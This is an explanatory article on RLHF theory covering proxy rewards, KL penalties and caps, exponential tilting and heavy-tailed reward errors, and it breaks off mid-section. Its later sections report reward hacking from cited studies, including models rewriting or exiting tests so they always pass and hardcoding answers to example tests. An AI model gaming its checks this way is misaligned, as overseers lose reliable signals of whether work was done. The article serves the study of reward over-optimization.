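# Heavy-tailed reward errors and the limits of KL-bounded optimization against a proxy reward

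## What are a proxy reward, a KL limit and a heavy-tailed error?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. It starts from a model that can already answer questions, usually one fine-tuned on example answers. This model is the reference policy, written π_ref; a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, they usually also limit how far the trained policy may move from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The protection this limit gives depends on the reward model's errors, especially how often very large ones occur.

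### From human comparisons to a proxy reward

People find it hard to mark responses consistently on a numerical scale, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed in early experiments, but comparisons turned out to be almost as useful. They showed labelers four responses to the same prompt and asked for the best one. The standard version, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, uses pairs and a statistical model of choice named after Bradley and Terry. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a person prefers A with probability

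P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers build the reward model by giving a language model an output layer that produces a single number, then adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability, under this formula, of the choices people made.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses. The predicted probability also levels off as the difference between scores grows. A lead of 10 already gives the higher-scoring response a 99.995% chance of being chosen, so comparisons between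 two such responses provide almost no information about whether the lead should be 10 or 100.

The score that comes out of this process is the proxy reward, U. What the designers actually want from a response, put on the same scale, is its true utility, V, and the difference is the error, X:

U = V + X.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also defines the error as proxy reward minus target reward. Defining X as U − V requires no assumptions, but claiming that X has a particular property, such as being independent of V, does. Training uses only U, so the algorithm reinforces a response with U = 3 equally whether V = 3 and the error is 0, or V = 0 and the error is 3. A response whose proxy reward is high because its error is high is an exploit.

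Some of the error comes from the labels. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on four-way choices about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Labels can also be consistent without reflecting what the designers wanted. The same team trained a summarization model on 60,000 human labels, and it learned mostly to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts. The team suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Other errors arise in fitting the reward model to the labels. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because they happen to raise the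 score.

Nobody observes V directly, so experimenters often substitute a stronger evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and fitted smaller proxy models to those labels. They could then give any response both a proxy score and a gold score, which made the error measurable, but only relative to another reward model rather than to human wishes.

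### The KL divergence

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: for each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after training and its probability before, then average these logarithms using the trained policy's probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

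Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an ordinary one and an exploit. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and training shifts these to 90% and 10%. Then

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 · ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

So the exploit has become ten times as frequent with a KL of about a seventh of a nat. A policy that always produced the exploit would have a KL of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. KL depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them, so that the reference policy's probabilities are the weights, gives 0.071 nats in this example. Real models have far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the trained policy and average their log ratios.

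### Penalty, cap, target and early stopping

The most common limit is a KL penalty. Training then maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL, where β is a positive number that the developers choose. The policy that achieves this maximum is the reference policy reweighted by exp(U/β). With β = 0.1, the penalty for the shift in the example is 0.0144 units of reward. The shift raises the average proxy reward by 0.09 times the exploit's lead in score, so it increases the training objective whenever that lead exceeds 0.16. The penalty does not cap the KL, and a large enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite KL.

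A KL cap sets a maximum KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the problem in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* as maximizing the average proxy reward while keeping KL within a fixed budget ε, and describe a budget set in advance as the consensus recipe against over-optimization. KL below the cap is not penalized. If ε is 0.2 nats, the policy can raise the exploit's probability to 10%, as in the example, but cannot raise it to 100%, whether the exploit's proxy reward is higher by 0.1 or by 1,000.

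Ziegler and colleagues took an intermediate approach in some experiments, choosing a target KL and letting β vary. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. β rose when the measured KL was above the target and fell when it was below, by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for training the model to write descriptively and 10 nats for cheerful text. For summarization they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

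Finally, early stopping limits the KL without a KL term. Gao and colleagues found that the KL from the initial policy rises steadily during reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty, so ending the run sooner keeps it smaller. In their experiments, an explicit penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did, since the gold score at a given KL was the same regardless of β. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

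Developers can also select for proxy reward without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL of the resulting distribution from the reference policy grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N.

### Why limit the KL at all?

All these methods have the same justification. The reward model is typically trained on comparisons involving responses from the reference policy, so it may be less accurate on the trained policy's responses if its training data included few like them. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the KL term keeps the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is their learned reward. (The term also kept their text coherent and on topic, which the labelers were not asked to judge.) In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024)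 call limiting the consequences of reward-model errors the main purpose of the penalty, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point.

The argument assumes that the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's typical responses, and that a small KL keeps the trained policy's responses typical in the way that matters for the score. Results from Gao and colleagues give this some support, since the gold score at first rose with the proxy score as the KL grew, and later fell. But a KL limit does not improve the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because training still maximizes the wrong objective within the limit. One alternative is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues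 did this by collecting comparisons on the policy's new responses and refitting the reward model to them, which helped with summarization but made little difference to style.

According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still used a KL term in 2026. But many developers of reasoning models have dropped it because their training runs are longer and their rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, are harder to exploit.

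### Light and heavy tails

The error X of a response drawn at random from the reference policy has a distribution whose upper tail describes how quickly large errors become rare. The distribution is light-tailed if P(X > x), the chance that the error exceeds x, shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential function of x. It is heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential. For every t > 0, exp(tx) · P(X > x) then grows without limit as x increases, and the average of exp(tX) is infinite.

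| Distribution of the error | Tail | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (mean 0, variance 1) | light | 3 in 10 million | about 1 in 10^545 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | light | 1 in 148 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 | heavy | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2,500 |

An error of 50 will in practice never occur under the normal or the exponential distribution. Under the power law, it is only a hundred times rarer than an error of 5, and a developer who samples a few thousand responses should expect to see one.

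The likely cause of a high average therefore depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose the average of two independent errors is above 25. Either one error above 50 or two errors above 25 could have produced it. Under the power law, the chance of an error above 50 is about 1 in 1,250 and the chance of two errors above 25 is 1 in 390,625, so the single extreme value is some 300 times as likely. Under the normal distribution, two moderately large errors are more likely by a factor of more than 10^269. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, with odds of only two to one in favor of the single large error. Kwa and colleagues also note that when a sum of heavy-tailed values is large, one extreme value is the most likely cause.

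A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so there is a largest error and the distribution of errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

The average proxy reward of a policy can thus depend on a few responses with very large errors. The KL is also an average over responses, but it is computed from the logarithms of probability ratios, not from the sizes of the errors. Gao and colleagues noted that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change a policy's behavior substantially within a small KL limit, and Kwa and colleagues later proved that heavy-tailed errors permit a very high proxy reward at a KL close to zero. The usual argument for KL limits assumes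 that the reward model can be trusted when a policy is this close to its reference. These results raise the question of whether a small KL guarantees that a higher proxy reward brings higher true utility.

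## Which policy does a KL penalty select?

Exponential tilting gives the policy that maximizes proxy reward U minus a KL penalty of strength β. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β), then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1. Much of the theory of KL-limited training starts from this formula, but the formula holds only when the constant is finite, and heavy-tailed rewards make it infinite.

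### Deriving the formula

Fix a prompt, and write E_π[U] for the average proxy reward of the responses that policy π produces. The aim is to find the policy with the largest value of

J(π) = E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Define a number Z and a candidate policy π*:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β),

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Assume for now that Z is finite. Taking logarithms in the definition of π* and solving for the reward gives

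U(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z.

Now put this expression for U into J and write out the KL as a sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy. The KL divergence from π* is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum value is β · ln Z. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, brought this result to language model fine-tuning. According to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), it was already known in work that treats control as inference.

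The last equation also implies that every other policy falls short of the best possible J by exactly β times its KL from π*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same identity for decisions taken in several steps, provided the rewards are bounded.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with calculus instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave J unchanged, which happens when U(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is equal for all responses. So if one response has a higher reward than another, its β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be higher by the same amount.

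### The odds between two responses

Z disappears when one divides the optimal probability of one response, a, by that of another, b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((U(a) − U(b))/β).

Training multiplies the odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and β. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *GARDO* to explain reward hacking in image generators. If two images are equally likely under the reference policy and the proxy reward ranks them in the wrong order, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

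Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so it doesn't matter that human comparisons leave the absolute level of the reward undetermined. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Suppose rewards are scaled to a variance of 1 and one response scores one standard deviation higher than another. The optimal policy then multiplies the higher-scoring response's odds against the other by about 22,000 at the β Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries (0.1), and by about 300 trillion at the β they used for Reddit posts (0.03).

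### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is ordinary, with reference probability 0.9 and proxy reward 0. B has probability 0.0999 and reward 1, and C has probability 0.0001 and reward 5. With β = 1 the weights are

- A: 0.9 · exp(0) = 0.9
- B: 0.0999 · exp(1) = 0.272
- C: 0.0001 · exp(5) = 0.0148

Their sum, Z, is 1.186, and dividing by it gives C a probability of 1.25%. With β = 0.5 the exponents double, so the factor for C rises from 148 to 22,026. Its weight becomes 2.20 out of a total of 3.84, a probability of 57%.

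| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.11% | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 3.06 | 4.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 5.00 | 9.21 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 adds about one percentage point to C's probability. Halving it again, to 0.5, adds 56 points and multiplies the KL by 40. A developer who had tried only the larger values would have had little warning of this jump.

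As β approaches zero, the optimal policy always produces the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing an average reward. On that account, the KL term only opposes this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a single decision, the best J is within β · ln(1/p_min) of the highest reward, where p_min is the smallest reference probability. In the example, p_min is 0.0001 and the highest reward is 5, so at β = 0.1 the best J is at least 4.08.

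### How a cap corresponds to a value of β

A KL cap leads to the same family of policies as a KL penalty. Suppose the tilted policy for some β has a KL of exactly ε. Any other policy with a KL of at most ε has no larger a penalty, so if it also had a higher average reward, it would have a higher J. But the tilted policy maximizes J, so it has the highest average reward of all policies within a cap of ε.

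Each attainable value of ε matches a single β, because the KL of the tilted policy rises steadily as β falls. Its rate of increase with respect to 1/β is 1/β times the variance of the reward under that policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tilted policy with the matching β is the unique solution to the capped problem. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the solution for responses in which each token depends on the preceding ones. In the example, a cap of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.66, with C at 13% and an average proxy reward of 0.95. A cap above 9.21 nats has no effect, because even a policy that always produces C satisfies it.

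Yang and colleagues also show that any policy that comes close to the best reward under a cap must behave similarly to the tilted policy. If a policy stays within the cap and its average reward is within δ of the best, its KL from the tilted policy is at most δ/β. At β = 0.66, a shortfall of 0.05 limits this KL to less than 0.08 nats.

However, the correspondence between β and a KL cap holds for only one reward function. Suppose C's reward were 50 instead of 5. With β still at 1, the optimal policy would produce C almost every time. With the cap still at 1 nat, C's probability would rise only from 13% to between 15% and 16%, although the average proxy reward would rise from 0.95 to nearly 8. The β matching that cap would be about 6.6. Rewards also differ across prompts, so a penalty with the same β for every prompt gives a different KL on each, and capping each prompt at the same KL amounts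 to using a different β for each.

### The policy as a Bayesian posterior

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then renormalizes. Korbak and colleagues propose reading the reference policy as the prior, exp(U/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. A large β makes the evidence weak, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

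To make the evidence a genuine probability, they introduce an event that occurs with probability exp(U) for a given response, taking β as 1. This requires that rewards never be positive. If rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from all of them meets this requirement without changing the optimal policy. When the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

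One can sample from the selected policy in this example by drawing a response from the reference policy, keeping it with probability exp((U − 5)/β), and redrawing if it is rejected. At β = 1 this keeps every C, 1.8% of the Bs and 0.7% of the As. About 0.8% of all draws are kept, and C makes up 1.25% of those, as in the table.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view explains why KL-penalized training preserves the original model's fluency and variety. But the Bayesian view offers no protection against errors in the reward, because the evidence depends only on U. If the rewards have no highest value to subtract, exp(U/β) can no longer be the probability of an event, and it can be used as a weight only if Z is finite.

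### When the optimum does not exist

Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the reference policy's responses. With only three responses, Z is finite as long as their rewards are. When rewards have no upper bound, the average can be infinite, and then dividing by Z no longer gives a probability distribution. Careful statements of the formula therefore assume that Z is finite, as in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026).

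Whether the assumption holds depends on whether high rewards become rare fast enough to offset the growth of exp(U/β). For a normal distribution, they do at every β. If the reward has mean 0 and variance σ², it is still normal under the tilted policy, with the same variance and a mean of σ²/β. The KL is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in average reward is σ · √(2 · KL). Korbak and colleagues mention a finding that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF training, and say that the Bayesian view had yet to explain it. Normally distributed rewards would produce this pattern if training stayed close to the tilted policies.

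Exponential tails are the borderline case. If the chance of a reward above x is exp(−x), tilting turns the density exp(−x) into a multiple of exp(−(1 − 1/β)x). For β above 1, the tilted density decays and the average reward is β/(β − 1), which is 2 at β = 2, 5 at β = 1.25 and 101 at β = 1.01. At β = 1, the exponential no longer decays, so Z is infinite.

With a heavy tail, exp(U/β) grows faster than the tail probability shrinks, at every β. For the power law P(U > x) = 1/x² and a strong penalty, β = 10, the product exp(x/10)/x² falls until x = 20, then rises without limit, passing 1 near x = 90. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a range of tails with a single parameter θ in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). For a tail that shrinks like exp(−x^θ), Z is finite at every β if θ is above 1 and infinite at every β if θ is below 1. They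 note that arguments based on KL usually depend on exponential averages like Z, and so can fail when θ is below 1.

If Z is infinite, the penalized objective has no maximum. If we exclude all responses with a reward above some level m and tilt the rest, we get a proper policy. By the same algebra as before, its J is β · ln Z_m, where Z_m is the part of the average that comes from rewards up to m. As m rises, Z_m grows without bound, and so does J, however strong the penalty.

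A heavy-tailed error normally makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues note that heavy-tailed utility and error could offset each other and leave a light-tailed sum, but they do not expect this in practice. When J has no maximum, the formula cannot predict which policy training will approach. They think reward and KL are more likely to grow together than KL is to shrink to zero, and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. Capping KL instead of penalizing it does not avoid the problem. *What's in a ball?* (2015), on worst-case analysis with imperfect probability models, finds that unless the model's tail is rather light, the worst case within a given KL distance is infinitely bad, however small the distance.

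Real response sets are finite, so in practice Z is always finite and an optimal policy exists. That policy can still change abruptly with β. Suppose all ordinary responses have reward 0 and a single exploit has reward 50 and a reference probability of one in a trillion. At β = 2.5, the optimal policy produces the exploit 0.05% of the time, with a KL of 0.009 nats. At β = 1.5, it produces the exploit 99.7% of the time, with a KL of 27.5 nats. The exploit's log-odds rise by 50, its reward, for each unit increase in 1/β, so a larger reward would make the change more abrupt.

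### What an independent error does to true utility

So far utility and error have entered only through their sum. Suppose now that they are independent under the reference policy, so that a response's error gives no information about its utility. Write p(v) for the reference probability of utility v, and q(x) for that of error x. The probability of the pair is p(v) · q(x), and because exp((v + x)/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(x/β), tilting gives

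[p(v) · exp(v/β) / Z_V] · [q(x) · exp(x/β) / Z_X],

where Z_V and Z_X are the reference averages of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and Z is their product. The left-hand factor is exactly the distribution of utility that training on V itself would have produced at the same β. If Z is finite, then, the error makes no difference to the average true utility.

The error does increase the KL, which is now the sum of a part from the shift in utility and a part from the shift in error. Suppose utility V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1. Without any error, the optimal policy raises average utility by 1 at a KL of 0.5 nats. With an independent normal error of standard deviation 3, average utility still rises by 1, but average proxy reward rises by 10. The KL is then 5 nats, nine-tenths of which comes from the shift in error.

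Under a penalty with fixed β, this extra KL does not reduce utility. A cap limits total KL, so any KL used on error is unavailable for utility. With a cap of 0.5 nats, the same error would raise β to 3.2 and reduce the gain in utility from 1 to 0.32. A guarantee for a penalty therefore does not imply the same guarantee for a cap, even though both select from the same family of policies.

The result depends on the assumption that utility and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. The three-response example shows what can happen without independence. Suppose B's reward consists entirely of utility and C's entirely of error. No response then has both, and average true utility equals the probability of B. It rises from 0.10 under the reference policy to 0.23 at β = 1, then falls to 0.19 at β = 0.5 and is close to zero at β = 0.25.

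The independence assumption is also doubtful for finite response sets at the largest errors, where it matters most. Independence requires the same distribution of utilities at every level of error. If a single response has the largest error, the only utility at that level is that response's, and a policy that concentrates on the response gets that utility. If errors are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, Z_X is infinite, so the factorization does not apply.

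### Why training may not reach the optimum

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a trained model can fall short: the target π* may be wrong, or training may fail to reach it. Everything above concerns the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly describes the Bayesian result as something that training approaches as it converges. Actual training runs for a limited number of steps, estimates averages from samples, and adjusts a network that may be unable to represent π* exactly.

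The optimal policy can also be very far from the reference policy. If the rewards for a prompt were normal with variance 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would have an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference average, at a KL of 50 nats. Practically no sample from the reference policy would score that high, so training would have to reach the optimal policy through a long series of intermediate policies.

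Sampling matters most for rare exploits. In the three-response example, a run that begins by drawing 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a 90% chance of not sampling C among them. Training reinforces the responses it samples, so an unsampled C becomes more likely only if the changes that favor B also favor C. If C were never sampled, the run at β = 0.5 would settle on A and B alone, with B at 45% and a KL of 0.41 nats. Its J would be 0.25 instead of the optimal 0.67. But if B's reward is all utility and C's is all error, its average true utility would be 0.45, more than twice that of the policy that maximizes J.

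## Must an exploit already have probability under the reference policy?

Strictly speaking, an exploit must already have nonzero probability under the reference policy. Exponential tilting only reweights that policy, so a response with zero probability stays at zero however high its proxy reward, and any policy that did produce it would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. But a language model assigns every string of tokens some probability, so this condition rules out almost nothing. The practical questions are how much probability an exploit needs and whether training can find it.

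### From zero to very small probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has positive probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Suppose an exploit consists of 10 tokens, each scoring 20 below the most likely token at that point. Each token then has a probability of at most exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion, and the whole string has a probability of at most exp(−200), or about 1 in 10^87.

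Sampling methods can reduce small probabilities to zero. In top-p sampling, the model draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) set this share at 95% for 325 training runs on programming problems. An exploit that needs an excluded token cannot appear in such a run until training on other responses makes that token likely enough to be included.

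Most exploits can also be written in many ways. For example, a program can avoid failing its tests by exiting before they run, and many different strings of code do this. The relevant probability is the total over all such strings, which can be far larger than the probability of any single one.

### How much probability is enough?

Let an exploit have reference probability p, and let every other response have the same proxy reward, lower than the exploit's by A. The optimal policy's odds of producing the exploit are

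[p/(1 − p)] · exp(A/β).

The exploit takes more than half the probability when these odds exceed 1. For small p, that happens when

A > β · ln(1/p).

Even extreme rarity under the reference policy gives limited protection, because the reward lead an exploit needs grows logarithmically with its rarity. Making an exploit a million times rarer raises the required lead by only 13.8β.

| p | ln(1/p) | Lead needed at β = 0.1 | Lead needed at β = 0.001 | Largest share under a 10-nat cap | Average draws to find it |
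| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^−3 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10^−9 | 20.7 | 2.07 | 0.021 | 52% | 1 billion |
| 10^−100 | 230.3 | 23.0 | 0.23 | 4.4% | 10^100 |

The second column also gives the KL, in nats, of a policy that always produces the exploit. Under a 10-nat cap, even an exploit with a reference probability of 10^−100 could make up 4.4% of responses.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no lead can exceed 1, so at β = 0.1 only exploits with a reference probability above about 1 in 22,000 can take over. But many training runs use a much weaker penalty. Deng and colleagues gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, with a default β of 0.001. An exploit that passes the tests has a lead of 3 over code that compiles but fails them, so by the formula it would take over at any reference probability above about 10^−1303. This is only a rough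 guide, because their training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of responses, but a penalty this weak still hardly restricts which exploits the optimal policy can contain.

The tail of the error distribution determines whether rare errors are large enough to pass the threshold. At β = 1, an exploit with a probability of one in a billion needs a lead of 20.7. With that probability, a normally distributed error with variance 1 exceeds only about 6, while an error that follows the power law P(X > x) = 1/x² exceeds about 31,600. Under the power law, the margin over the threshold widens as the probability falls.

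### Competition from correct answers

The threshold assumes that the exploit scores higher than everything else. Many rewards for mathematics and programming have only two values, pass and fail, so an exploit and a correct solution can tie. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) emphasizes that the optimal policy keeps the odds between equally rewarded responses the same as under the reference policy.

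Suppose the reference policy solves one problem 20% of the time and exploits its tests 0.1% of the time. With β close to zero, the optimal policy always passes, but the exploit accounts for 0.1 out of every 20.1 passes, or 0.5%. On a problem that the model never solves, the same exploit would have nearly all the probability. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an extreme version of the second case. It uses 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions fail and exploits pass.

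Competition may also explain why the order of training problems matters. Deng and colleagues found that exploits took over sooner when training started with easy problems than under many other orderings. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when the model has already discovered an exploit and few correct answers compete with it.

### How training can find a rare exploit

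Training reinforces only the responses it samples, and an exploit with probability p takes about 1/p samples to appear. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 responses each. If an exploit's probability stayed fixed at 10^−3, it would appear about 59 times in such a run. If it stayed at 10^−9, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 0.006% in one run and about 2% across all 19.3 million responses in the 325 runs.

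Drawing more responses per prompt should therefore help training find exploits, and Deng and colleagues report that it can make exploits take over in fewer training steps. They compared 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt and measured the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were exploits. But a step with 64 responses per prompt uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so reaching that point in fewer steps doesn't necessarily take fewer samples.

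Best-of-N selects among responses without training the policy, so it can return a good response or an exploit only if the reference policy samples it. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) say the central premise of such methods is that the reference policy already gives high-reward responses a non-negligible probability. They measure this with a coverage term, which equals 1/p when the ideal policy always gives one response of reference probability p.

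Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, changes the distribution it samples from. Suppose an exploit has three parts, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 given the previous ones, so the full exploit has a probability of 1 in a billion. If each part raises the proxy reward, training can find the first within about 1,000 draws and make it common, then do the same for the second and third. This takes a few thousand draws, plus those needed to reinforce each part.

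The penalty applies to every stage. At β = 0.1, each of the three parts must add 0.69 to the reward to become the majority behavior, for a total of 2.07, which is what the full exploit needs. A smaller addition still speeds up discovery. Adding 0.5 for the first part would raise its probability from 0.1% to 13%, and the second part would then appear in far more samples.

This gradual path requires partial exploits that earn more reward than the policy's usual responses and are common enough to sample. It doesn't exist when only the complete exploit earns any reward. For example, if a reward model gives a huge score to one particular string of 20 tokens and nothing for matching only 19 of them, sampling gives no information about where to look. A search with access to the reward model's internals might still find the string. The gradual path also fails if the partial exploit scores below an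 ordinary response, because training then makes it rarer.

He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in a small example with a three-layer network and a reward that has several separate peaks. Ordinary training failed to raise the reward when β was large, and the policy collapsed onto only a few of the peaks when β was small. When they increased the reward for good samples that differed from the others, training found every peak, including the one least likely under the reference policy.

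They also periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, so that good images the original model rarely produced can become common. Rare exploits can become common in the same way. If each round of training reaches its optimum, n rounds with the same β have the effect of one round with β/n. At β = 0.1, ten rounds would reduce the reward lead that a one-in-a-billion exploit needs from 2.07 to 0.21.

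### Learning an exploit on one prompt and using it on another

A model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an exploit reinforced on one prompt can become more likely on others where the model has never sampled it. In one of their environments, Deng and colleagues showed the model the example tests and gave full reward for passing those alone. At first, ordinary wrong code that happened to pass was fairly common and answers hardcoded for the examples were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated. They also used their runs to fit a simulator in which outcomes on one prompt can change behavior on others. The three prompts estimated to spread exploits most strongly came from unrelated programming problems, and the sampled answers to all three were shortcuts or hardcoded values.

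They estimated the initial exploit rate, p, from 1,024 responses per prompt in the main environment, and a higher p did not always lead to an earlier takeover. Runs from the same starting model also differed according to learning rate, prompt order and chance.

Sharing parameters can also suppress exploits. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. For each problem, they measured the share of the probability on accepted answers that went to the wrong one, then averaged this share over problems.

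That share was 12.8% before reinforcement learning, and the formula predicts that it will stay there. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the average was 16%, but the ten runs varied so much that their median was slightly below the starting share. A higher learning rate gave a clearer result, with an average rise of 60 percentage points. When every problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

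This happens because training raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of those that score below it. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on some prompts, training makes that answer less likely there. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, the answer also becomes less likely on the prompt where the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts the answer on every prompt, training only raises its probability. Whether an exploit spreads therefore depends on which other prompts the model tries it on and what reward it gets there.

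A KL penalty opposes both kinds of change. Where training had suppressed the wrong answers, Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3, which returned those answers to their starting share and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in programming. Without regularization, the model exploited the tests in 49.8% of its responses under one prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit but left accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

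### What a few examples before RL can do

The most direct way to test the role of p is to raise it before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, but also by changing the problem or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers checked every answer against the original problem but did not use the result in the training reward.

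They first ran reinforcement learning on eight publicly available models without extra preparation, and two learned to exploit the test. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were exploits that o4-mini had produced unprompted.

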